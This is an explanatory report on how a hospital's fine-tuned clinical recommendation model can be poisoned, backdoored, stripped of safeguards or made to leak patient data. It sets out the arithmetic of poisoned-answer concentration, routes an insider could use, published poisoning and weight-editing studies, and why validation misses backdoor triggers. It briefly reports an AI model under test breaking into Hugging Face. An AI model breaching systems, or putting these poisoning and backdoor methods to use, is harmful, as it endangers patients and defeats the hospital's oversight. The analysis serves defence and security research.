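# Attacks on a hospital's fine-tuned clinical AI model: data poisoning, backdoors, loss of safeguards and patient data leakage

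## How does a hospital fine-tune a recommendation model, and where could it be attacked?

A clinical recommendation model is a language model that reads a patient's record and suggests tests, treatments or referrals to a clinician, who decides whether to follow the suggestions. A hospital can make one by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on the hospital's own records. Fine-tuning exposes the model to four kinds of attack. An attacker can falsify the training data, plant behaviour that appears only in response to a hidden signal, weaken the model's safeguards, or extract patients' details from the finished model.

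*Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models* (He, Zhang and Li, 2026) describes how three general-purpose models were adapted with outpatient records from West China Hospital in Chengdu. The models took a patient's department, sex, age, diagnosis, main complaint and history, and produced a list of laboratory tests, drugs with doses, and advice. For a 68-year-old man with diabetes and raised blood lipids at a follow-up visit, the unadapted model wrote a general paragraph about managing diabetes. The adapted model listed blood tests, 11 units of insulin a day and a daily tablet. Its drug list matched the doctor's actual order except that it omitted a cholesterol-lowering drug. The input printed in the paper contains no insulin dose, so the model may have learned the clinic's prescribing habits or memorized a record from its training data, and one example is not enough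 to tell which.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and the training loss

A hospital starts with a base model, a general or medical model that it obtains from outside and then adapts. The model's weights are billions of numbers that together determine what text it produces after a given input. He and colleagues chose open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, with eight or nine billion weights so that hospitals could run them on modest hardware. Some base models are already medical. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examined several models, including Meditron, a general model that its developers had trained further on clinical guidelines and biomedical papers before releasing it.

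Fine-tuning is further training of the base model on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a task. Each example is a pair: a patient note x and the desired answer y. For each pair the training software computes a number called the loss:

L = −log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model, in its present state, gives to the answer y after the note x. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so in practice the loss is a sum over the tokens of the answer:

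L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the desired answer were a single token, the loss would be 4.6 when the model gave that token a probability of 0.01, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 at 0.9. After each batch of examples, the software shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This makes the model more likely to write y after x, and after notes that resemble x.

No term in this formula measures whether y is good medicine. Training raises the probability of y by the same rule whether y is a sound order, a typing error or an attacker's fabrication.

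Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory and computing time. Most of the hospital projects described here use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. If W₀ is one of the base model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, then the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + BA

in the notation of *An Edge–Cloud Collaborative ECG-Assisted Diagnostic System*, a project that used LoRA to write heart reports. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers in place of about 16.8 million, which is less than 1%. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, recommend the method for modest data and hardware. It also has a consequence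 for security. The trained matrices fit in a small separate file, and that file, which turns a public model into the hospital's own, is easy to copy and easy to swap.

A little over a thousand examples can double a small model's accuracy on a narrow task. In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) fine-tuned eight small open models on about 1,250 emergency cases, going through the data three times. The smallest Llama model assigned the right triage level in 29% of test cases before fine-tuning, 61% after LoRA and 65% after full fine-tuning. For a somewhat larger Qwen model, LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning. Hospitals benefit from this sensitivity to a small training set, but it might also help an attacker who can write some of the examples.

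Many hospitals do not fine-tune. Asan Medical Center (2026) in Seoul runs a system that finds passages in the hospital's own protocols and has a model answer from them. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a very large open-weight model that Hokkaido University Hospital runs inside a closed network. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tested six models at Lausanne University Hospital without fine-tuning them, because many institutions lack the computing resources for it. None of the six gave consistently satisfactory decision support. Hospitals that do not fine-tune still depend on a supplier's weights, but they have no fine-tuning data of their own that anyone could falsify.

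### A constructed hospital

A hypothetical hospital serves as the running example. It downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it with LoRA on 10,000 patient notes, each paired with a recommendation. Every quarter it retrains the model, adding recent records and its clinicians' corrections to the model's suggestions.

The size of the dataset is realistic. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health, and He and colleagues on roughly 16,500 outpatients. The quarterly schedule is more of an assumption. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) lists scheduled retraining, monitoring and returning to an earlier version when something goes wrong as responses to changing clinical data. But the West China project trained on two months of records and had not yet entered routine care. Using 10,000 pairs also keeps the arithmetic simple, since 100 falsified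 pairs give a contamination rate (the share of harmful or falsified examples) of 1%.

### The pipeline and the people who can reach it

The hospital starts by downloading a model that someone else has trained. Xu and colleagues took their weights from Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models, and ran them with the site's own software library. The hospital will probably never see the data used to train the weights, and whoever trained them could have left in behaviour that ordinary use does not reveal. Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, estimates that one poisoned model from a vendor could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once. The estimate comes from a scenario based on earlier security research, not from a real incident. Hospitals can also supply models to each other. Seoul National University Hospital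 has released a clinical reasoning model on Hugging Face, according to Seoul National University's *How AI Is Transforming Medicine at SNUH* (2026).

Attackers can also target the software used to load and run the model. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026), from University Hospital Bonn, identifies open-source components, packaged software environments and the code that loads a model as possible sources of a data breach, even when the model runs on the hospital's own server. Malicious model files are rare, but they do circulate. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), Düzgün scanned about 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. The main campaign hid a remote-control program for Windows in the model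 file. Such a program endangers a hospital's computers and data more directly than its medical advice, and scanning for one would not reveal a behaviour trained into the weights. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face itself, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026). Breaking into the site is not the same as altering the weights stored there, but hospitals can hardly assume that the site is beyond an attacker's reach.

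Next, a data analyst extracts the records. He et al., for example, took outpatient visits from the hospital's data platform and excluded patients whose main complaint or history was missing. The analyst decides which patients the model learns from, and can add, change or drop records in bulk. Record-keeping staff, nurses and doctors can falsify only the entries that their jobs entitle them to write. Abtahi considers this kind of insider the most realistic attacker, someone with ordinary access to data collection and a general idea of how the model works, but no access to its code or to the training machines.

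Patients can also influence the record, because doctors write down what patients tell them. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, lists patients who misreport their condition for insurance money or sick leave among the possible attackers. Clinical notes also often contain autofilled and templated text (*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, 2026), which doesn't express anyone's judgement about the patient. Someone who edits a template changes every note it later fills.

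The hospital then de-identifies the data by removing or replacing names, addresses, dates and other details that could identify a patient. In Lausanne, Xu and colleagues shifted all the dates in a document by the same random interval of one to three years, which hid the real dates but preserved the time between events. They also scored how well different models detected identifying details, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. The best general-purpose models reached only 0.34, while an older type of model trained for the task reached 0.94. An analyst or contractor who runs this step can leave a field untouched, deliberately or by mistake, and any names in it then enter the training set. Fine-tuned models can later reproduce such details, as Li and colleagues found with the Yale records.

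The hospital must also supply the desired answers. He and colleagues used what doctors had actually ordered. Such data is cheap and plentiful, but it teaches the model past practice, including its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had no referral decisions in their dataset, so they had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, derive suitable specialties from each patient's diagnosis. A hospital could also pay annotators to write or correct answers. Each method puts different people in control of y: the ordering doctor, the maker and operator of the other model, or the annotator and the contractor who employs them. Of everyone with access to the data, these people have the most direct influence on what the model recommends, because training makes the model more likely to produce y. An annotator could use this influence without any technical skill.

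A few people can control the training, because it may need only one machine. He and colleagues needed a single graphics processor, and Zhang and colleagues needed one server with four. Whoever runs the machine can substitute another dataset, change the training settings, or replace a checkpoint, which is a version of the model's weights saved during training. If the hospital rents computing from a cloud provider, the provider's staff may be able to do the same and may also have a copy of the records. Chang and colleagues observe that researchers usually assume such a provider is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it runs the service as agreed but tries to learn private information from it. That assumption leaves out tampering by a contractor with a grudge or by someone using a compromised account.

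The design of an evaluation limits which problems it can catch. He and colleagues compared the model's wording with the doctors' recorded orders and also had five endocrinologists rate 300 recommendations. They found 32 that at least one endocrinologist judged potentially risky, even though nobody had attacked the model. With roughly one in ten recommendations already flagged, a reviewer would have no obvious reason to suspect intent if an attacker's falsified examples added a few more. Scoring against recorded orders can also miss an attack. If the hospital draws its test and training cases from the same records, falsified orders can end up in both, and the model then scores higher for reproducing them. The people who choose the test cases or set the pass mark can also hide a problem without changing the model.

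Once the model passes, the hospital connects it to its record system. KMed.ai, which Seoul National University Hospital developed with the internet company Naver, summarizes records and offers clinicians recommendations in real time, according to Asia Business Daily's *Sharing Leading Models in Public Healthcare AI*. Ordinary users can now question the model and study its answers. They cannot change its weights, but this access is enough for some attempts to extract training data. Administrators who can reach the model file can do more, including replacing it. The system also begins to store sensitive data of its own. At Bonn, Nowak and colleagues found that chat histories, prompts and server logs needed their own protection, and the hospital agreed to keep chats for no more than 30 days.

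When a hospital retrains a model on user feedback, some of those users help write its training data. Seoul National University reports that the Seoul hospital refined KMed.ai with structured feedback from its physicians. This gives anyone whose corrections the hospital collects another opportunity to tamper with the desired answers used in training. In one scenario in Abtahi's analysis, an insider submits biased feedback so that a decision-support model comes to favour particular drugs. Abtahi rates this attack very hard to detect because the result would look like normal variation between clinicians, but the rating is a judgement without field data to support it.

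Honest feedback can also harm a model. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 encounters in which clinicians had edited notes drafted by a commercial AI product, and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's input did not support. For example, a clinician might add a recent laboratory result that the model never received. Even if the result is correct, a model that trains on it learns to write laboratory results it has not seen. In experiments on partly synthetic discharge summaries, fine-tuning on the raw edits increased unsupported content, and filtering out the unsupported edits first largely prevented this. The evidence concerns notes rather than treatment recommendations, but the constructed hospital would face the same problem whenever a doctor corrected a suggestion based on something said at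 the bedside.

If a hospital retrains its model on user feedback, a fall in feedback would leave a few persistent contributors with a large share of the new examples. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) reports that feedback fell below its pilot level when a university hospital in Brussels extended an assistant from 28 physicians to 1,028 users. That assistant looked up documents and did not retrain on feedback. Deleting a bad record removes its influence from the next version if the hospital starts each quarter's training from the base model, but the influence can survive if training continues from the last checkpoint.

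### Four attacks

Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase, a pattern or an attribute of the patient. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but a supplier or an engineer can also plant one by changing the model's weights. Safety bypass through fine-tuning means that fine-tuning weakens or removes the model's safeguards, which are its trained tendencies to refuse harmful requests, warn of danger and defer to a clinician. This can happen without an attacker. Patient data leakage means that the model discloses information about people whose records trained it, which may be a passage from a note or only the fact that a person's record was in the training set.

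| Attack | Where it can enter | Access it needs | What it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Patient records, extraction, target answers, clinician feedback | Permission to write or select some of the training data | Accuracy, for all patients or a chosen group |
| Backdoor | The same points, and also the supplier's weights, the training run and stored checkpoints | Permission to write training data, or control of a model file | Accuracy or safe conduct, when the trigger is present |
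| Safety bypass through fine-tuning | Choice of training examples, the training run, retraining | Control over part of the training data or over training itself | Safe conduct |
| Patient data leakage | Failed de-identification creates the exposure; extraction happens through the deployed model or a copied model file | Permission to query the model, or a copy of its weights | Confidentiality |

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model reads while answering. It targets a model in use, so *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) places it in a separate class from attacks on the model itself.

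Researchers usually measure an attack's strength by its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which it produces the result the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, the test cases are inputs that contain the trigger. Suppose the example hospital's model has a backdoor meant to make it recommend a certain drug. If testers put the trigger into 200 patient notes and the model recommends the drug in 150 of them, the attack success rate is 75%. The share of patients harmed could be lower, because few real notes may contain the trigger and clinicians may reject the advice. Testers also need to compare the result with an untampered model's recommendations for the same patients. If that model would have recommended the drug for 60 of them on ordinary medical grounds, the backdoored model made only 90 more recommendations than it would have.

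## How does poisoned training data change what the model recommends?

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to give the answer paired with each note in its training data. If some of those answers are falsified, the model's recommendation for a note depends largely on how many falsified and how many genuine answers were paired with similar notes.

### The arithmetic of a falsified answer

Suppose the training data contain m honest examples and k falsified ones, and the model has no means of telling their notes apart. Every honest example gives the same correct answer, and every falsified one gives the same false answer. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the false answer after such a note, which leaves 1 − q for the correct one. The loss over all these examples is

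L(q) = −k log q − m log(1 − q)

A higher q lowers the first term and raises the second. The loss is smallest where its slope is zero:

−k/q + m/(1 − q) = 0

q = k/(k + m)

Training that minimizes the loss thus teaches the model to give the false answer about as often as it occurs in the data.

In the constructed hospital, 200 of the 10,000 notes concern one question, whether patients with kidney disease should receive a certain painkiller. An attacker falsifies the answers in 100 of them. The contamination rate is only 1%, but on this question k and m are both 100, so q is 0.5. If the attacker instead spread the 100 false answers evenly over fifty questions of the same size, each question would have two, and q would be 0.01. Adding 90,000 honest notes about other subjects would cut the contamination rate to 0.1% but leave q at 0.5. This may partly explain a finding in *Poisoning Attacks on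 LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), that the number of poisoned samples needed in backdoor experiments stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew.

The effect of q on recommendations depends on how the hospital runs the model. Suppose 99 or 101 of the 200 examples are false. If the software draws each answer at random according to the model's probabilities, about half of these patients get the false recommendation in either case. If it always picks the most probable answer, none of them get it with 99 false examples and all of them get it with 101. With this second setting, fewer false examples are enough when honest doctors disagree. For example, if 60 of the 200 answers are false and the 140 honest ones are split 50, 50 and 40 among three acceptable drugs, the false answer is the most common with only 30% of the examples.

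The formula is a simplification. Real notes vary, and if the falsified ones share a feature, the model can learn to give the false answer only when that feature is present, which is how a backdoor forms. The base model also already has medical knowledge, and a short fine-tuning run stops well before the loss reaches its minimum. Both would tend to keep q below k/(k + m) when the false answer contradicts what the base model learned. The falsified examples may also have a wider effect than the formula covers, by changing answers to related questions that nobody tampered with.

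Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested conditions close to the formula's assumptions. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, and nearer 50% once he allowed for differences in length. When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59% in the largest of these models. Training therefore discounted random errors a little, but in nearly every version of the experiment it did not discount consistent ones, although it somewhat discounted one rule that corrupted only the first step of a calculation. Frequency mattered a great deal.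 When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%.

These models had no earlier knowledge of mathematics to counteract the false rule, so the experiment supports the formula where its assumptions hold but doesn't show how strongly a medical base model would resist. It does suggest that coordinated falsification is more dangerous than the same number of honest labelling errors, which tend to be inconsistent with one another.

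### Fine-tuning on falsified advice

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested the attack on recommendations based on real patients' records. They had GPT-4 shorten 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. GPT-4 then wrote a clean answer and a harmful answer to each of three questions about every patient: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drug to prescribe, and which tests to order. The harmful answers advised against the vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin (a pair that raises the risk of serious bleeding), or ordered unnecessary scans. The team used 1,000 of the notes for fine-tuning and 200 for testing.

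The table shows the share of test patients for whom each model made the recommendation after fine-tuning on clean answers and after fine-tuning on poisoned ones.

| Model | Vaccine | Dangerous drug pair | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 49.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 19.9% → 77.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 36.3% → 100% |
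| Llama 2 7B | 95.0% → 1.5% | 1.5% → 91.0% | 23.9% → 90.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 86.6% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 80.6% | 22.4% → 81.6% |
| PMC-Llama 13B (medical) | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% | 23.9% → 84.6% |

With 200 test patients, the margins of error are moderate (the interval for GPT-4o's 20.4% runs from about 15% to 26%), and the changes are far larger. The comparison with clean fine-tuning matters because clean fine-tuning alone changed some models' recommendations substantially. Llama 2 70B recommended the vaccine for only 8% of patients before any fine-tuning, so comparing the poisoned model's 2.5% with that figure would have shown almost no effect from the attack.

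Yang and colleagues found that some of the resulting advice was dangerous for the particular patient, such as ibuprofen for people with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The models also gave plausible reasons for the bad advice, because the harmful answers in their training data included such reasons. A clinician has less reason to be suspicious when the model fluently explains why a patient's illness rules out a vaccine than when it advises against the vaccine without explanation. The effect also appeared in tests on 200 patient summaries from published case reports, a different kind of text from the notes used in training.

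The team also varied the share of poisoned examples. As the share rose, harmful recommendations became more common in every task and model tested this way. The effect levelled off at about 75% for CT scans and X-rays but kept growing for vaccines and ultrasound. The GPT models were less affected than the Llama 2 models, which Yang and colleagues tentatively attribute to the GPT models' broader background knowledge. Size alone gave no clear protection, since the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 responded in much the same way. Yang and colleagues conclude that complex medical tasks need a higher concentration of poisoned examples than the simpler tasks in earlier research.

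The large changes in the table apparently come from models that saw only falsified answers. When m is zero, the formula gives a q of 1, but GPT-4o still recommended the vaccine to a fifth of patients and left out the dangerous pair for two fifths. Llama 3.3 came much closer to the formula's prediction. Prior knowledge and incomplete training could both explain the gap, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

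The more important limitation for a hospital is that each task asked a single question about every patient, so the poisoned share of the whole dataset was also the poisoned share on that question. In the constructed hospital, poisoned answers make up 1% of the whole dataset but 50% of the answers to the affected question. Yang and colleagues did not test the case a hospital would most like to know about, in which a small group of falsified answers is mixed with thousands of honest answers to other questions.

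The researchers also tested whether standard medical exams would expose the poisoned models. GPT-4o versions trained only on poisoned answers scored close to the clean versions on three standard sets of medical questions. On MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, the version poisoned to prescribe the dangerous pair of drugs scored 80.2%, against 80.8% for its clean counterpart. The version poisoned to order extra tests scored 81.5%, against 80.2%. Most of the nine comparisons showed little change, but two showed drops that chance doesn't easily explain. The largest was from 67.7% to 61.2%, on questions about research abstracts. The researchers could see that drop only because they had trained a clean version for comparison. A hospital with a single model would probably have taken 61.2% for the model's normal score.

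An earlier study more closely resembled a hospital's own pipeline. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BioGPT, a biomedical model based on GPT-2's design, with 65,000 de-identified notes on breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. They then trained it on question-and-answer pairs that inserted an attacker's chosen drug or procedure into otherwise fluent answers. In one test, the poisoned model recommended treating diarrhoea with a drug that protects the bladder during chemotherapy, when the correct answer was loperamide. The poisoned models used the chosen terms much more often than the clean models did.

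Das and colleagues conclude that standard measures of text quality hardly distinguish the poisoned answers from clean ones. Their figures support this for fluency but not for overlap with the reference answers, where the poisoned models scored about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the clean BioGPT models scored between 0.85 and 1.0. A hospital with reliable reference answers to the same questions could therefore have noticed a difference. The test covered only 44 basic questions, which the team expanded with synonyms, and BioGPT was a weak model even in 2024.

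### Evidence from newer models

The models that Yang and colleagues attacked are all old now, with none released after 2024. Their version of GPT-4o dates from May of that year. Newer models in their experiment were not consistently safer. Llama 3.3 was more susceptible than the Llama 2 models, and GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 on vaccines and the drug pair but ordered more scans. The closest experiments from 2026 test related questions but do not repeat the clinical experiment.

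Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether a false fact learned in training changes later decisions. They trained eight models, including the recent Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities, and trained matching versions on true statements. When asked directly, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of tests. The same models then played a game in which they answered seven yes-or-no questions about where a country's capital was, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the models trained on true statements.

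Two other results are less reassuring. The share of correct choices fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, which is more than the rise in choices of the false capital explains, because a mixture of true and false answers can lead to a third city that is also wrong. Facts that passed the direct test could also still be associated with changed decisions. In the smallest model, after 500 false statements per fact, 26 of the 63 choices that switched from the true capital to the false one involved facts on which the direct test still favoured the truth. If clinical models behave similarly, a hospital can't rely on asking its model whether the painkiller is safe in kidney disease, and has to test what the model recommends to patients with kidney disease.

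Tian and Rizoiu also help explain why exam scores reveal so little about poisoning. On a broad test of academic and professional subjects, Qwen3.5-9B lost 4.4 points after training on false capitals and 4.1 after training on true ones. Both kinds of training reduced the model's general knowledge, and the falsehoods added only 0.3 points to the loss.

The effect of the share of poisoned training data may depend on whether a model reasons in writing before it answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, raising the share of subtly harmful advice in steps from 0% to 100%. The study measured general conduct, such as compliance with harmful requests, but not treatment recommendations. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B behaved like a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share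 passed 75%, and the change was clear only at 90%. With reasoning off, its conduct shifted steadily as the share rose. Whether reasoning hides harmful recommendations in the same way is untested, but a hospital that evaluates a model with reasoning on and later turns it off to save time would be using a model whose behaviour it had not evaluated.

Researchers have also begun to poison the reasoning in training examples. According to AI News Security's *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, a summary of a 2026 preprint, flawed reasoning in a few examples lowered compact medical models' accuracy on chosen subjects. An annotator who checks only final answers might miss such flaws.

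### Falsehoods that arrive with the base model

A supplier makes a base model by pretraining it on an enormous collection of general text, before anyone adapts it to a task. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack at this stage by inserting false medical articles into The Pile, a public text collection that many developers have used. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made models more likely to produce harmful medical text, but their scores on common medical benchmarks matched those of clean models.

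According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, researchers trained one clean and six poisoned models with 1.3 billion weights each, on 31.4 billion tokens. False articles about general medicine, drugs or neurosurgery made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' data. An older OpenAI model wrote 50,000 such articles for less than $100. The researchers also trained models with 4 billion weights on about 105 billion tokens. To judge harm, they had the models continue short openings about medical subjects and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand.

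The much smaller share of 0.001% comes from an experiment on vaccines, in which one million of 100 billion tokens were poisoned. That is about 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to the passage of the paper that Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes. At this share, the effect was modest, far short of the reversals that Yang and colleagues produced by fine-tuning.

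A tiny share of a huge dataset can matter for the same reason as the 100 kidney notes. A false article competes only with accurate text on the same subject, and some subjects have little of it. The supplement shows that common topics such as depression and stroke appear most often in The Pile, while the names of particular drugs are among the rarest medical terms. An attacker who wants to promote or discredit one drug therefore has fewer accurate documents to outweigh.

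A hospital can receive this attack in the model weights it downloads, because the supplier did the pretraining. The attacker needs no access to the hospital or the supplier. Alber and colleagues classed several of The Pile's sources as vulnerable, including general web pages, discussion sites and video subtitles, because anyone can publish there without expert review. An attacker could put false material online when developers' software is due to collect pages, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where some of the team work. NYU Langone's account also mentions GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 as targets, but the paper's supplement describes small models that the team trained itself.

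The experiment is limited evidence of a risk to patients, because its models were small and completed passages of text, whereas a clinical model would answer a question about a named patient. Suppliers also train their models after pretraining to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which might remove the effects of the poisoning. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested this in models with 600 million to 7 billion weights. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, three of four attacks still had measurable effects after the later training. A simpler attack, which only made the model useless, persisted when just 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

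The hospital would fine-tune the model after all this. If its records contain many accurate examples on the poisoned subject, they should push the model back towards the correct answer. But fine-tuning would not correct a falsehood about a rare drug that the hospital hardly ever prescribes, and the hospital's own test cases would rarely cover that drug.

An attacker who has the model's weights can change them directly instead of poisoning the training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) changed about 1.1% of a model's weights, all in one layer, so that the model associated a drug or disease with a false fact. In tests on 1,025 biomedical statements, the false completions became much more probable, even when the team rephrased the question, and the models' general ability to predict text did not change.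 In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, edits based on medical licensing questions changed 36% of the model's answers. The models are old, but the work showed early on that a model trained on clean data can still be compromised. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs*, Das and colleagues had tried a similar edit on BioGPT with clumsier results, as the edited models' answers overlapped far less with the reference answers than the clean models' did.

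Someone could edit a popular open-weight model in this way and re-upload it under a credible name. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, warn hospitals about this route in particular, because privacy rules often lead them to choose open models they can run on site.

### Routes inside the hospital

Within the hospital, k and m depend on who writes the notes, who chooses them and who supplies the answers.

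An attacker can change what the model recommends by falsifying only the notes and leaving the answers paired with them unchanged. Suppose a doctor correctly prescribes the painkiller to patients with healthy kidneys. If someone later alters those patients' records to show kidney disease, every pair now teaches the model to give the painkiller in kidney disease. A reviewer who checked only the doctor's orders would find nothing wrong. Falsifying notes takes more effort than falsifying answers, because the altered entry has to agree with the rest of the note. If it doesn't, the model may rely on the other details and learn less from the change.

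The analyst who extracts the records can raise q without writing anything false, by leaving out honest examples. With 100 false and 100 honest examples, q is one half. If the analyst drops 50 of the honest ones, perhaps with a filter that looks reasonable, q rises to two thirds. Extraction can also do harm by accident, for example when a rule that excludes incomplete records removes most of one department's patients.

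When annotators write the target answers, the way a hospital divides up the work can increase the risk. Hospitals may well assign annotation by specialty, with a kidney specialist answering the kidney questions. This makes medical sense, but one person may then write all 200 answers on the question in the example. That annotator would control everything the model learns about the painkiller while writing only 2% of the dataset. Giving some of the notes to a second annotator would change m and produce disagreements that somebody could investigate.

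Clinician feedback usually comes in smaller quantities than records do, so each contribution has more influence. In Abtahi's scenario of biased feedback, a hospital adapts its model with 1,000 to 5,000 feedback examples and the insider submits 100 to 200 of them, or 2% to 20%. The insider's share of the feedback on one drug could be far higher. The scenario concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers, a scoring model learns to predict the rankings, and training then favours answers with high scores. The formula doesn't apply directly here because biased rankings corrupt the scoring model first, and its errors can then affect answers to notes that no clinician ever ranked. Abtahi has medium confidence in the scenario, which is based on laboratory studies of other systems.

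A false recommendation can also persist after the attacker has stopped. If a hospital trains its model on its doctors' orders, a bad suggestion that a doctor accepts becomes a target answer for the next version. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that clinicians accepted bad suggestions in a trial of an AI adviser in sixteen Kenyan primary-care clinics, though nobody had attacked the system. Harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians followed them fully or partly in 59% of those cases, although follow-up found no patient who came to harm.

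Suppose 101 of the constructed hospital's 200 kidney answers are false and the software always takes the most probable answer, so the model suggests the painkiller to every such patient. If 200 more of these patients arrive over the next quarter and doctors accept the suggestion 59% of the time, they will place 118 wrong orders. Adding these cases to the dataset makes 219 of 400 answers wrong, or 55%. The false share then rises towards 59% over further quarters without any new tampering. If the software instead drew answers at random according to their probabilities, the model would suggest the painkiller to about half of the new patients and doctors would accept about 60 of these suggestions. The false share would then fall to about 40% and keep falling. The 59% comes from different clinics and a different kind of error, so the figures are only illustrative, but they show that an acceptance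 rate above one half can be enough to keep a poisoned answer in the majority.

AI-written documentation can create a similar loop through clinical notes. Many hospitals use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. The scribe may write down whatever a patient says, and the note may later be used to train both the recommendation model and the scribe itself. In another of Abtahi's scenarios, an organized group sends 200 to 500 people to appointments over 12 to 18 months with rehearsed medical histories, at a cost of $20,000 to $200,000. The scribe would accurately record what they said, so nobody would have to break into a computer. Abtahi has low confidence in this scenario and knows of no precedent. Hundreds of people would also have to keep the plan secret. Their false notes would make up less than 0.1% of the data, so the notes would have to concentrate on a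 narrow question to have much effect.

A fault in the scribe is easier to imagine. If it habitually records that a patient tolerated a drug well when the patient said nothing about side effects, nearly the same words will appear in the notes of every doctor who uses it. Krestnikov's models did not filter out consistent errors of this kind, and the recommendation model would learn from this one in the same way whether an attacker or a careless software update introduced it. Someone who later searched the records for confirmation would find many doctors who appeared to agree, although a single program had written all of their notes.

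## How does a backdoor hide until a trigger appears?

A backdoor affects only patients whose notes contain its trigger, whereas the falsified answers described so far affect every patient whose notes resemble the poisoned ones. Researchers therefore measure both the attack success rate on inputs with the trigger and the model's ordinary performance on inputs without it. An attacker wants a high success rate and ordinary performance that matches an untampered model's.

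### What ordinary validation measures

A hospital validates its model on ordinary notes. Let f be the share of those notes that contain the trigger, A₀ the model's accuracy on notes without it, and A₁ its accuracy on notes with it. The hospital sees only the combined accuracy:

A = (1 − f)A₀ + fA₁

Suppose the example hospital's model gives a correct recommendation for 85% of ordinary notes and a wrong one for every note with the trigger. If one note in 1,000 contains the trigger, the overall accuracy is 84.9%. A test set of 300 notes has about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of containing no trigger at all. If one note does contain it, reviewers see one wrong recommendation among about 45 others.

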